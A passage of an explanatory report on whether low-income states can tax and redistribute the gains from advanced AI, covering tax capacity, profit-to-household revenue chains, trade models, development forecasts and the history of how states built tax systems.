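# Could Low-Income States Tax and Redistribute the Gains from Advanced AI?

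## What capturing and redistributing AI gains would require

When a shopkeeper in Malawi pays for a chatbot subscription, the money goes to a firm in California or Beijing, and the Malawian government may get none of it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) notes that AI development is concentrated in a few high-income countries and China. Most of the profits will probably go to the same places. Governments of poor countries could tax some of this money and spend it on their citizens, and rich countries and AI companies could also share it voluntarily. Both approaches depend on laws, tax offices and payment systems that have little to do with AI.

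### Terms

A low-income state is the government of a country in the World Bank's lowest income group. Each July the Bank sorts economies by gross national income per person, which is everything a country's residents earn in a year, at home or abroad, divided by the population. The Bank set the ceiling for the lowest group at $1,135 for 2024 and adjusts it every year for inflation. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026), about two dozen economies now belong to the group, or 11 percent of the 218 the Bank classifies, compared with 30 percent of a shorter list in 1987. Togo left the group in July 2026, mostly because a census lowered its population estimate by 11.7 percent, which raised its measured income per person without strengthening its tax offices.

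The International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses broader country groups than the World Bank's low-income category. It classes close to 60 countries as "low-income developing countries", and its *Macroeconomic Developments and Prospects in Low-Income Countries* (2026) covers the 70 eligible for its lending trust for poorer members. The World Bank places many of these countries one step above low-income, so averages for the IMF's groups describe the poorest states only loosely.

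Transformative AI means AI that can do most economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Taxing chatbot subscriptions is part of the ordinary problem of taxing digital commerce. But if machines did most paid work, a large part of the world's income might pass through the firms that own them, and far more money would be at stake.

Much of that income could be economic rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep a resource or firm in its present use. If an AI company would keep serving a market for a profit of $10 million but makes $30 million there because it has few rivals, the extra $20 million is rent. Tax designers like rent because a government can, in principle, take much of it without driving the firm away. This works best for something like a copper mine, since the ore cannot move. The rent from an AI model is much less tied to any one place,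 and the model's owner has some choice over which country to report it in.

A tax base is the income, sales or property to which a tax applies. Tax capacity is a state's ability to identify, assess and collect taxes. The IMF's *Building Tax Capacity in Developing Countries* (2023) counts policy, institutions and technical skill as parts of it. A parliament can quickly pass a 30 percent tax on foreign software firms, but assessing their earnings and collecting the tax requires auditors, data and legal powers that hold up in court.

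International tax rules divide the right to tax a company's profit between the source country, where the company earns the income, and the residence country, where it is based for tax purposes. A low-income state with many AI users and no AI companies is a source country. This puts it at a disadvantage, because most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there.

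Benefit sharing covers deliberate efforts to give other countries AI resources, access to AI systems, or money earned from AI. Clare and colleagues give examples of each: a shared pool of computing power modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory; lower prices for AI services in poorer countries; and a company's pledge to give away profits above some threshold. Only the money can fund a budget or a cash payment, though it may do little for a country that wants its own AI industry.

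### Gaining, collecting and delivering

Arguments about AI and poor countries often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether a country gains from AI, whether its government can collect part of the gain, and whether the money reaches the people meant to have it. If nurses in a rural district start using a free AI system that helps them spot pneumonia, the country is better off, but the treasury receives nothing because nobody has paid for anything. If the government wins a tax settlement from a foreign AI company and spends it on debt interest and salaries in the capital, poor households see no change. A foundation, on the other hand, might send cash directly to villagers' phones without involving a tax office.

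A government's taxes and spending can together leave the poor worse off. In a World Bank report on raising revenue in developing countries, Bachas, Okunogbe and colleagues (2026) conclude that in many of these countries taxes and transfers together leave more people in poverty than they lift out. For example, a family that receives $20 a year in benefits and pays $30 in taxes on fuel, soap and cooking oil is $10 poorer. Economists use fiscal incidence analysis to work out who ends up richer or poorer after counting taxes, transfers and public services.

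### From a firm's profit to a household

For a tax on AI profits, the path from the firm to the household is a chain of multiplications:

money delivered = profit earned from the country's users × share the law allows it to tax × tax rate × share actually collected × share reaching intended households

This example uses round numbers and does not describe an actual country. AI firms make $100 million in a year from a country's users. The law makes 20 percent of that, or $20 million, taxable. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the firms owe $6 million. The tax office collects half of it, and 70 percent of the $3 million collected reaches the intended households, which receive $2.1 million.

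$100 million × 20% × 30% × 50% × 70% = $2.1 million

About two cents of each dollar is redistributed, or roughly ten cents per person per year in a country of 20 million people. Of the other $97.9 million, about $80 million is beyond the country's legal reach, so other governments tax it or nobody does. The firms keep $14 million as after-tax profit and another $3 million in taxes that they owe but do not pay. The remaining $0.9 million may cover administration, be lost to corruption, or fund other public spending, such as a road.

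A collection rate of 50 percent is in line with estimates for existing taxes. *Building Tax Capacity for Growth and Development*, an IMF study by Baer, Bellon and colleagues (2025), reports that low-income countries on average fail to collect 41 percent of the value-added tax (VAT) due under current law. VAT is a consumption tax that sellers hand over to the government at each stage of sale. For corporate income tax, the study cites an estimate that 52 percent goes uncollected in twelve Latin American countries, all of them better off than the low-income group. The businesses behind these figures mostly have premises and staff inside the country, which an AI company on another continent may not. The 70 percent figure for delivery is purely an assumption.

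VAT also shows how losses at successive links multiply. Baer and colleagues calculate that in 2022, VAT in low-income developing countries with low tax revenue raised only 27 percent of what the standard rate would have yielded on all consumption. If sellers hand over 59 percent of the VAT they owe, exemptions and reduced rates must already have cut the potential yield to about 46 percent (0.46 × 0.59 = 0.27). This split is rough because the two averages cover somewhat different countries.

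The same proportional improvement at any step in the chain increases the delivered sum equally. For example, raising collection by a tenth, from 50 to 55 percent, also raises the delivered sum by a tenth, to $2.31 million. A collapse at one step would reduce the sum by far more than improvements of this size would add.

| Change to the illustrative case | Money delivered |
|---|---|
| No change | $2.1 million |
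| Collection rises from 50% to 60% | $2.52 million |
| Taxable share falls from 20% to 2% | $0.21 million |
| Taxable share 2%, collection 60%, delivery 80% | $0.29 million |
| Taxable share 2%, collection and delivery both 100% | $0.6 million |
| Taxable share 100%, all else as in the original case | $10.5 million |

When only 2 percent of the profit is taxable, even perfect tax collection and payment delivery could not restore the original $2.1 million, because neither rate can exceed 100 percent. Full taxing rights would raise the original sum fivefold, but about nine-tenths of the profit would still not reach the intended households.

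The amount of AI profit also limits how much a state could redistribute. Paying $10 a year to each of 20 million people would cost $200 million. If the state collected 2.1 cents per dollar of profit, AI firms would have to make about $9.5 billion a year in profit from the country's users. That is about two-fifths of national income, which is $22.7 billion at $1,135 per person. Firms seem very unlikely to make that much from people this poor.

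The links also affect one another. A higher tax rate gives a multinational more reason to engage in profit shifting, which means arranging its internal payments so that profit appears in a low-tax country. If it does, the taxable share shrinks. Other routes remove or replace some of the links. A tax on a firm's sales removes the need to measure its profit. A benefit-sharing payment from abroad replaces every link up to collection with the donor's willingness to pay. Delivery remains a problem in all of these cases if the aim is to get money to households.

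### Gains that never pass through the treasury

The formula leaves out gains from lower prices, better services and higher wages, as well as losses such as the jobs that AI displaces. For a low-income country, these gains could well be worth more than any tax on AI profits, given how small the sums above are. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* is mostly about such gains. Its director, Gaurav Nayyar, called AI "a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity" for problems that earlier efforts have failed to solve, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*. Some of these gains can spread without a redistribution scheme. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source AI models, hundreds of millions of times in total. But poor infrastructure limits this spread. In sub-Saharan Africa,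 nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet, according to Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth*.

Governments collect tax on some of these gains later, when people spend them. A farmer whose harvest improves because of AI advice on pests probably works in the informal sector, outside registration and tax records, and pays no income tax on the extra earnings. But she pays VAT when she spends them on roofing sheets from a registered shop.

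### What low-income governments collect now

Tax revenue in low-income countries averaged 13 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's annual output) in 2023, up from around 10 percent in the early 1990s. The average was 19 percent in middle-income countries and 31 percent in high-income countries. These figures come from *Tax revenue context* by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles tax statistics. On an income of $1,135 per head, 13 percent is about $150 per person per year, which has to fund most of a government's spending on schools, clinics, police, roads and interest on its debts. The IMF and World Bank Group's *Principles for Effective and Efficient Support for Domestic Resource Mobilization (DRM)* (2026) recommends tax revenue of at least 15 percent of GDP, and some 85 percent of low-income countries fall short of that.

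In the IMF's wider group of low-income developing countries, taxes supply only a little over half of government revenue. Foreign grants, mineral royalties and fees make up much of the rest. Grants fell from about 6 percent of GDP in the early 2000s to 3 percent, according to the IMF's *World Revenue Longitudinal Database (WoRLD)* (2026). Mansour and Sawadogo (2026) calculate in *Developing Countries Feel Squeeze From Lower Natural Resource Revenue, Falling Foreign Aid* that general-purpose grants and non-tax income from oil, gas and mining in developing countries have fallen by a combined 3.8 percent of GDP since 2000. Tax revenue rose by 2.6 percent of GDP over the same period, so better tax collection has replaced about two-thirds of the loss.

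Poorer countries also draw on different taxes. *Methodology and Overview of the IMF's World Revenue Longitudinal Database* (Mansour, Verhoeven and colleagues, 2025) gives the breakdown below for 2010–20.

| Share of tax revenue | Low-income developing countries | Emerging market economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and production (VAT, excises and similar) | 44.6% | 46.2% | 43.6% |
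| Income and profits | 32.1% | 35.2% | 46.4% |
| International trade | 19.0% | 10.2% | 1.7% |
| Other | 4.3% | 8.4% | 8.3% |

Sales and trade taxes bring in almost 64 percent of the total in the poorest group. Income tax brings in 32 percent, but its base is narrower than that share suggests. The IMF and World Bank Group observe that where much of the population lives below the poverty line, personal income tax becomes in effect a payroll tax on public employees, and that tax breaks for foreign investors reduce the tax on company profits. Baer and colleagues put annual property taxes at only about 0.15 percent of GDP. They also find that the special offices for large taxpayers in low-income countries handle about 5 percent of corporate taxpayers and bring in 63 percent of revenue.

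Low-income states collect most of their tax revenue at points officials can easily reach, such as ports, fuel importers, ministry payrolls and the accounts of a few big firms. A foreign AI service passes through none of these. Among the taxes that already raise substantial revenue, the closest fit is VAT, which a country can also charge on imported digital services. However, VAT taxes what the country's own users spend, not the AI company's profit.

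## Where the gains from AI arise and who owns them

The gains from AI can reach a poor country in four forms: cheaper goods and services, higher wages, better prices for its exports, and profits on assets it owns. Its government can tax some of these far more easily than others.

Gains from AI are hardest to tax when they take the form of lower prices. If a clinic in Burkina Faso pays $200 less for record-keeping software because AI wrote most of the code, the clinic keeps the $200 and owes no tax on it. The VAT on the software also falls, since it is a percentage of the price.

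Governments can tax higher wages when employers deduct income tax from pay, but most workers in poor countries have no such employer. According to the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, nearly 90 percent of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work in firms with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves.

Export earnings are easier to tax. If data-center construction pushes up the price of copper, mining companies in the Democratic Republic of Congo earn more on each ton, and the government can collect royalties and profit tax at the mine.

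Profits from AI itself may be the largest gain, and poor countries own few of the assets that earn them. The World Bank lists 17 leading AI-related companies with publicly traded shares, all headquartered in the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands. A low-income state could buy shares in such companies. It could also host and tax their data centers, but *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) attributes the lasting surplus to the AI's intellectual property rather than the servers.

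AI may make a country's imports cheaper but also push down the prices of its exports. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, with both effects counted, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person over ten years in OECD and G20 countries, which are mostly rich or middle-income. Cheaper imports account for up to half of the gain in the OECD's Latin American and eastern European members. The paper also simulates a country that adopts no AI while every other country does. That country pays less for imports but loses export revenue to more productive rivals, so its people may end up little better off. Low-income states are closest to this case because they use AI least, although those that sell coffee or ore face less competition from AI than a country that sells accounting services.

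### A trade model with two regions

Economists often study trade and wages with the Heckscher–Ohlin model, in which each country exports goods that make heavy use of whatever it has in abundance. A country with many engineers sells machinery, and one with many workers who left school early sells clothing. Because both countries face the same world prices, in the model an engineer earns the same in either place, and so does a garment worker. The model therefore implies that the rich North is richer than the poor South only because more of its workers are skilled.

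A 2026 version of the model adds AI that can replace skilled workers but cannot do unskilled work. As the supply of AI grows, skilled labor becomes plentiful and its wage falls, while the unskilled wage rises because production still needs both kinds of labor and unskilled labor is now relatively scarce. With unlimited AI, the two wages become equal. Most of the North's workers are skilled, so the North loses its wage advantage.

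The owners of AI also earn rents, and in the model 80 percent of these go to the North. As an illustration, suppose the world has 100 people, 20 in the North and 80 in the South. Three-quarters of northerners and one-eighth of southerners are skilled. Before AI, a skilled worker earns $30 a day and an unskilled worker $10. Afterward, everyone earns $15 a day in wages, and AI rents total $1,500 a day, an average of $15 per person.

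| Average per person per day | North | South | North's multiple of the South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage before AI | $25 | $12.50 | 2 |
| Wage after AI | $15 | $15 | 1 |
| AI rent | $60 | $3.75 | 16 |
| Total income after AI | $75 | $18.75 | 4 |

The average southerner is 50 percent better off and earns the same wage as a northerner, but the income gap has doubled. To keep the gap at its original two to one, the South would have to own 53 percent of the rents. As rents grow relative to wages, the required share rises toward two-thirds. In the 2026 model, the required share is also about two-thirds, although the exact figure depends on the model's settings. The required share is high because most people live in the South, so its rents have to be divided among many more people.

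Taxes could achieve the same distribution as ownership. In the example, using them to raise the South's share from 20 to 53 percent would require transferring a third of all AI rents from the North to the South, or about 42 percent of what the North receives. The hypothetical tax chain in the previous section delivered about 2 percent of AI profits to households.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models a country behind the technological frontier, where foreigners own part of the AI that the economy uses. For the country's residents, this has the same effect on inequality as an AI system that keeps its earnings, because in both cases the money is gone before domestic policy can redistribute it.

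The model's wage result depends on AI replacing skilled workers. If AI instead makes lawyers and engineers more productive, employers may want more of them, and wages could diverge along with rents. Both effects seem likely. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 14.2 percent of jobs in high-income countries and complement the workers in 18.7 percent. Unskilled wages rise in the model, but robots that sew or harvest would push them down. In the Bank's scenario where AI spreads to routine manual work, more than half of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are exposed to AI by 2035, versus a quarter in its moderate scenario.

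The model also attributes the whole income gap between countries to skills, whereas economists usually attribute roughly half of it to them. A nurse in a hospital without reliable power produces less than an equally skilled nurse elsewhere, and cheap AI expertise does not fix the power supply. So wages would probably converge less than the model predicts, even if AI did replace skilled workers.

### Whether AI firms keep their profits

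In the example, the North gets its $60 a day only if AI companies keep charging well above cost. If several companies sell AI of similar quality, competition pushes the price toward the cost of chips and electricity, so users keep most of the gain and little profit is left to tax. Filippucci and colleagues assume this kind of competition over their ten-year horizon, but note that strong and persistent monopoly power would change the result.

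Falling prices give some support to the competitive case. According to the World Bank, the price of a given amount of output from a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 to a few cents between 2022 and 2024. Companies also publish some models that anyone can download and run, which limits what their rivals can charge. But the share of notable new models released this way has fallen steadily since 2020. The Bank also expects the biggest US companies to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which few newcomers could match. Older AI could plausibly become nearly free while companies earn large profits on the best systems.

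How companies and their customers split the savings can decide whether a country gains at all. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, models a small economy whose firms replace local work with foreign AI agents. An accounting firm, for example, may serve its local clients with fewer staff and send part of each fee abroad. The country has to earn the foreign currency for those payments by producing goods and services that it can trade. With balanced trade, and with exporters not yet using AI themselves, residents' total spending, which equals their income, is:

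income = output of tradable goods ÷ (share of spending on tradable goods + share of spending on local services × share of local-service revenue paid to foreign AI suppliers)

Suppose the country produces $100 million of tradable goods. Residents spend 40 percent of their income on such goods, 30 percent on local services that AI can help provide, and the rest on work that only people can do. Without foreign AI, income is $100 million ÷ 0.40, or $250 million. If service firms start sending 20 percent of their revenue to foreign AI suppliers, income falls to $100 million ÷ 0.46, or about $217 million.

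This calculation applies once wages have fallen as low as workers will accept. After that point, displaced workers stop working instead of moving to other jobs, and tradable output stays the same. Lower prices can make up for some of the lost income, depending on how much of the saving the supplier keeps. Suppose a task costs $100 when a local worker does it, and an AI agent that can do it costs almost nothing to run. Using Brazil's national accounts, Levy Yeyati finds that if the supplier charges more than about $15, further use of agents in local services reduces the country's output net of what it pays abroad, even at constant prices. For exporters the limit is higher, at about $66, because cheaper production lets them sell more and earn foreign currency. If agents later become cheaper, residents may consume more even while their incomes fall.

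The thresholds could be quite different in a low-income state, which is much poorer than Brazil and has lower wages, so agents save firms less money. But the model shows that payments to foreign suppliers can shrink the domestic incomes that a government already taxes, a loss that a comparison of AI profits alone would miss.

### Losing the advantage of cheap labor

The two-region model compares the world before and after AI but leaves out any investment or new industries in between. Many countries have escaped poverty by using low wages to win export orders, then moving into more valuable work. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) warns that AI could reverse developing countries' gains from joining the world economy over the past half century.

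They argue that AI and automation tend to save labor, which hurts countries whose main advantage is cheap workers, and to save natural resources, which hurts exporters of raw materials. These technologies also tend to produce winner-takes-all markets, in which a few firms, mostly in rich countries, capture the profits. In the two-region model, profits also go mostly to rich countries, but unskilled workers gain because AI does only skilled work. If machines can also do factory work cheaply, those workers lose their wage gains and their countries lose their route to growth.

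The evidence on outsourcing is mixed. The World Bank reports that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025 on one large online freelance platform. Some of the other studies it reviews find that AI increases outsourcing by making workers more productive, while others find no measurable effect. In South Asia, generative AI has cut monthly job listings by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations that it can most easily replace. Across 84 economies, the Bank finds a strong negative effect on such listings in high-income countries and no statistically significant effect elsewhere.

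There is less evidence about factories. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* reports estimates that automation could remove up to 60 percent of jobs in Bangladesh's garment industry by 2030. This is a forecast of how many jobs machines might replace, and low wages give factory owners less reason to buy the machines.

India, the Philippines and Bangladesh have all moved beyond the low-income group, partly through industries such as call centers and garment exports. Most low-income states have little of either to lose, so their main danger is that this path closes before they can take it. Even a small modern sector can contribute substantially to growth. In Kenya, which is somewhat richer than these states, finance, information technology and professional services provided 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019, according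 to the World Bank.

### The World Bank and UNDP forecasts

The World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) have emphasized very different implications of this evidence. When the World Bank (2026) launched its report, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that "AI has thrown developing economies a lifeline, and they should seize it". UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that AI could undo decades of progress by many poorer countries in narrowing the gap with richer ones.

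The Bank is optimistic partly because generative AI could automate only 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, less than a third of the share in high-income countries. It could also make workers more productive in another 16.2 percent, close to the high-income share.

But AI cannot improve the jobs of workers who have no access to it. In some high-income economies two in three people use AI tools, compared with close to 5 percent in many low-income countries, according to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*. A January 2026 UNDP article with the same title describes a "capability gap" between richer and poorer countries in the electricity, internet access and skills needed to use AI, and a "vulnerability gap" that leaves poorer people with less protection when AI disrupts their lives. In one sample, 4.7 percent of women's jobs were highly exposed to automation, compared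 with 2.4 percent of men's. Productivity gains also differ by sector, at 3 to 5 percent in finance and under 1 percent in agriculture, where many of the poorest people work, according to a presentation by UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific (Schellekens, *The Next Great Divergence*, 2025).

The Bank and UNDP disagree less than their headlines suggest. The Bank's scenarios show a "high probability" that AI will increase inequality between countries. In its baseline, the gap in AI use between high-income countries and the rest grows from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035. The Bank puts more weight on whether poor countries gain, and UNDP on whether they fall further behind. Poor countries can gain and still fall further behind, as they do in the two-region model.

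The Bank also estimates potential growth, the rate at which an economy can expand without overheating. In the most optimistic AI scenario, annual potential growth in the 2020s rises from 1.2 to 3.6 percent in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. The increase is three times as large in advanced economies, which cuts developing countries' lead in growth from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. Developing countries would still catch up, but more slowly. If those rates lasted, the ratio of rich-country to developing-country output would take about 56 years to halve, compared with about 25 years without AI.

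That average includes China and India and may not describe the poorest states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. These forecasts also concern AI much weaker than transformative AI. The Bank's growth estimates use current rates of adoption, and Filippucci and colleagues' basic exposure measure reflects what language models could do in 2023. With transformative AI, the distribution of ownership would matter far more than the share of today's office jobs that AI can assist.

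### What happens to existing taxes

AI can also reduce the revenue that governments already collect. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, simulates this for an average OECD country. The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit concerned with the economic effects of advanced AI, published the paper. Across its six scenarios, which are not presented as predictions, total tax revenue over ten years ranges from roughly flat to 15 percent lower. After paying for support to displaced workers, the government is up to 28 percent worse off.

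Revenue falls for three reasons. Most OECD countries tax wages more heavily than profits, so a shift from wages to profits lowers the average tax rate. Some of the profit goes to foreign companies that the government cannot tax. And gains that take the form of lower prices or free services create no new income to tax.

Suppose a worker earns $40,000 and the government collects 35 percent of it, or $14,000. Her employer replaces her with a foreign AI service that costs $10,000, and the employer's profit rises by $30,000. The government taxes that profit at 25 percent and collects $7,500, a little over half of what it collected before. If competitors then force the employer to pass its savings on to customers, the government loses most of the $7,500 too. The imbalance is similar in the United States, where RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* estimates that corporate tax rates would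 have to roughly double to match the tax on labor.

A low-income state has less of this kind of revenue to lose. It relies mainly on sales and trade taxes, and much of its income tax comes from public employees, whom it can choose whether to replace. A 15 percent fall in OECD revenue therefore does not imply a similar fall in Malawi or Mali. Low-income states also pay few unemployment benefits, so displaced workers and their families bear most of the cost themselves.

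The poorest states are more exposed through their income from abroad. When a call center loses its foreign clients, the government loses tax on the company's profits and its staff's wages, and then VAT as the staff spend less. The country also earns less foreign currency, so it imports less and collects less in customs duties.

Remittances, the money that migrants send home, work in a similar way. Suppose a cleaner in Paris loses her job and stops sending $1,000 a year to her family in Togo. If the family would have spent $600 of it in registered shops, at prices that include 15 percent VAT, Togo's government loses about $78 a year in VAT, even though it never taxed her wages.

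How soon this might happen depends on which jobs AI automates. Many migrants work in construction, cleaning and care, where AI has so far replaced few people. Rich countries might even need more builders for a time if AI owners spend their profits on houses and data centers. But office workers who lose their jobs may compete for manual work, and capable robots could replace migrants directly. Governments might also admit fewer foreign workers if their own citizens struggled to find work.

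AI could raise or lower mineral revenue. Data centers need metals that several developing countries export. But demand could later weaken if AI also helps manufacturers use less metal in each product, as Korinek and Stiglitz's concern about resource-saving technology suggests. A state that relies on one mineral might then lose revenue even if AI had displaced none of its workers.

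## How states acquire the ability to tax

Around 1910, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain collected an average of about 12 percent of GDP in taxes, slightly less than low-income countries collect now. By 2000 they collected about 46 percent. Besley and Persson (2013) use these figures in *Taxation and Development* to argue that nobody should take a state's power to tax for granted.

High tax rates alone do not bring in much money. Besley and Persson find that across 67 countries in the 1990s, top income tax rates were about the same in poor countries as in rich ones, yet the rich countries raised far more. Economic growth does not guarantee revenue either. In India, income tax brought in about 0.5 percent of GDP in 1986 and still did about two decades later, despite rapid growth, because exemptions had widened.

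The states that now tax heavily spent decades building the means to do it. They registered taxpayers, trained inspectors and made employers deduct income tax from wages. In 18 countries, most of them rich today, total tax rose from about 10 percent of national income to about 25 percent during the twentieth century, while income tax grew from about 5 percent of tax revenue to about half.

### Paying now for revenue later

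Besley and Persson treat tax capacity as an investment, like a road. Their model has two periods. In the first, a government can spend money on inspectors, registers and audits. These make evasion harder, which raises revenue in the second period. For the group in power, the investment is worth making if the following sum is positive:

net gain = (v₂ × R) − L − (v₁ × C)

R is the extra revenue, L is what citizens lose because evasion has become harder, and C is the cost of the investment. The terms v₁ and v₂ are what $1 of public money is worth to the ruling group in the first and second periods.

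Suppose a government spends $10 per person now on its ability to tax, and this raises $30 per person later. People had been spending $18 to evade that $30, for instance by keeping their businesses too small to attract attention, so paying it leaves them only $12 worse off. This looks like a good investment for the country. Whether it is good for the rulers depends on v₁ and v₂, which in turn depend on politics.

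In a simple model, two groups, each half the population, compete for power. The rulers can buy public goods such as defense, which benefit everyone, or hand out cash. If they can keep all the cash for their own group, $1 per head of the population gives each of their members $2. Spending the same amount on public goods is worth $1.50 to each citizen in peacetime and $2.50 when an invasion threatens. The rulers choose whichever is worth more to their own group, so in this case they hand out cash in peacetime and buy public goods under threat of invasion.

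| Situation | What the rulers buy | v₁ | v₂ | Net gain per member of the ruling group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers can keep all the cash and are sure to stay in office | Cash for their own group | 2 | 2 | $28 |
| Rulers can keep all the cash but have an even chance of losing office | Cash for their own group | 2 | 1 | −$2 |
| Rulers can keep all the cash but are sure to lose office | Cash for their own group | 2 | 0 | −$32 |
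| Rulers must share any cash equally, whoever holds office | Public goods | 1.5 | 1.5 | $18 |
| Invasion threatens, whoever holds office | Public goods | 2.5 | 2.5 | $38 |

A dictator who feels secure will build a tax office, and so will a government that has to share the revenue with other groups. A ruling group that can keep all the revenue but may soon lose power will not build one, because the next group would then keep all the revenue instead. Besley and Persson call this a weak state. Its rulers also risk having their successors use a strong tax office against them, which gives them another reason not to invest.

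Rulers also have more reason to invest in tax collection when incomes are higher. If incomes double and inspectors cost the same, the investment in the second row raises $60, costs citizens $24 and gives the rulers a net gain of $16, so the same insecure rulers would now make it. In practice, inspectors' salaries would probably rise with incomes, which would reduce the gain. In the model, spending on courts and land registries also encourages investment in tax collection, because it raises the incomes that a government can tax. A government that collects more tax, in turn, gains more from raising incomes.

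The evidence fits the model but does not prove it. Countries whose leaders have faced strong checks on their power since 1800, or since independence, tend to collect more tax today, even when Besley and Persson adjust for income. They find less evidence on political stability, which is hard to measure. Countries that raise a lot of revenue from income tax also have more bank lending, but in *The Origins of State Capacity* Besley and Persson warn against inferring that one causes the other, since in their theory the same political conditions produce both.

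### Employers, banks and business customers

A market trader who sells for cash may be the only person who knows what she earned, which leaves a tax inspector with nothing to check her figure against. If a supermarket hires her, it reports her salary to the tax office, and she can hide that income only if the supermarket also lies.

The economists Henrik Kleven, Claus Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez argued in 2009 that third-party information of this kind explains much of modern governments' power to tax. Large firms are especially useful to a tax office because they need accurate books to run the business, and anyone who sees those books could report a fraud. If each employee involved in a fraud has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that it comes out that year is about 5 percent with 5 employees involved and over 99 percent with 500.

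Bank records also help states tax firms. A firm can stay out of these records by dealing only in cash, but then it has trouble getting a loan, so firms that need banks more have more to lose by hiding.

Under VAT, a firm's customers can give the tax office evidence of its sales. Suppose the rate is 20 percent and a mill sells a bakery $100 of flour, adding $20 of VAT. The bakery sells the bread for $150 plus $30 of VAT. It deducts the $20 it paid from the $30 it charged and owes the government $10. The bakery needs an invoice from the mill to claim the deduction, and that invoice shows the tax office what the mill sold. The families who buy the bread have nothing to deduct, so they have little reason to ask for a receipt.

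In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) used two randomized experiments among more than 400,000 Chilean firms to test whether invoices keep firms honest. In one, the tax authority sent letters to randomly chosen firms announcing closer monitoring. The letters had less effect on transactions with a paper trail, as expected if invoices were already deterring evasion. The other experiment examined the trading partners of firms that expected an audit. Their suppliers also began to comply better, presumably because the firms wanted proper invoices for everything they bought.

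This is good evidence that paper trails deter evasion, at least in Chile, which is far richer than any low-income state. For paper trails to work, the tax office must be able to compare invoices, and buyers must declare their purchases. Some firms hide both purchases and sales to make the business look smaller.

In *Employment Structure and the Rise of the Modern Tax System*, Jensen (2019) studied employers' role over a much longer period, using household surveys from 100 countries and US data from 1870 to 2010. In poor countries, employees are mostly people with higher incomes, and most people earn too little to owe income tax. As a country develops, employee jobs spread down the income scale, and the income threshold for the tax falls with them. Because other changes that come with growth could explain this pattern, Jensen also examined a US development program from the 1950s and 1960s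 that moved workers into employee jobs, and found that it raised income tax revenue.

If AI closes off the factory and office jobs that countries that developed earlier relied on, a low-income state could lose both the wages and the employers who would have reported them. Its income tax might then never spread far beyond public employees. Sales of AI services are also only partly visible to the tax office, which gets a record when a registered business deducts the VAT on its subscription but not when a student pays for the same service on her phone.

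### War and representation

Many states built their tax systems to pay for wars, an argument associated with the sociologist Charles Tilly. In Besley and Persson's model, rival groups agree to fund defense because it benefits them both. Britain introduced its first income tax in the budget of 1798, during its wars with France, and the United States followed in 1861, during its civil war. Besley and Persson note that Sweden introduced a general income tax in 1861 and expanded it in 1903, both times to pay for its military. In 1944, Britain began deducting income tax from wages as people earned them. In the 18 countries with long records, the share of revenue from income tax jumped during both world wars and did not fall all the way back afterward.

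Latin America may be an exception. The sociologist Miguel Centeno argues that war did not build strong tax states there as it did in Europe. A government that can borrow abroad or rely on customs duties can pay its soldiers without building an income tax. The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst has suggested that some African states might be stronger if they had fought more wars with their neighbors, but there is no way to test this.

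The European record also overrepresents the winners. States that raised too little money were more likely to lose their wars and disappear, so studying only the survivors exaggerates how well war built tax offices. Causation can also run from taxation to military strength. *State Capacity, Institutions and Growth* (Bellon and Warwick, 2025) cites a study of the early modern Holy Roman Empire in which some territories reformed their taxes for reasons close to chance. Those territories raised more revenue, paid for larger armies and were more likely to survive.

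Another theory is that taxes come from a bargain in which citizens agree to pay and rulers give them services and a say in how the money is spent. The American colonists' demand for "no taxation without representation" is the best-known example. Countries with more checks on their leaders tend to collect more tax, which fits this theory, but most of the pattern for total revenue comes from countries with very few checks, which collect unusually little. The correlation also cannot show whether representation led to taxation or the reverse.

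Colonial history is evidence against any simple version of the bargain, because colonial governments taxed people who had little or no say. *Reforming tax systems in the developing world* (Dom and Miller, 2018) describes extracting revenue as these governments' main aim, although social pressure still shaped what they could do. In Besley and Persson's model, too, a secure autocrat invests in tax capacity. So representation probably helps a state to tax but is not essential. A government with plenty of oil money or aid has less need to bargain.

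### The tipping point

If taxes pay for the courts, schools and officials that make taxes easier to collect, a poor country can get stuck with too little revenue to build the institutions that would bring in more. Some economists think a country escapes this trap once its tax revenue passes a certain share of GDP.

In *Tax Capacity and Growth*, Gaspar, Jaramillo and Wingender (2016) looked for such a tipping point in data on 139 countries from 1965 to 2011. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. For example, a university might give a scholarship to every applicant who scores at least 80. Applicants who score 79 and 80 are nearly alike, so if those with 80 later earn much more, the scholarship is probably the reason.

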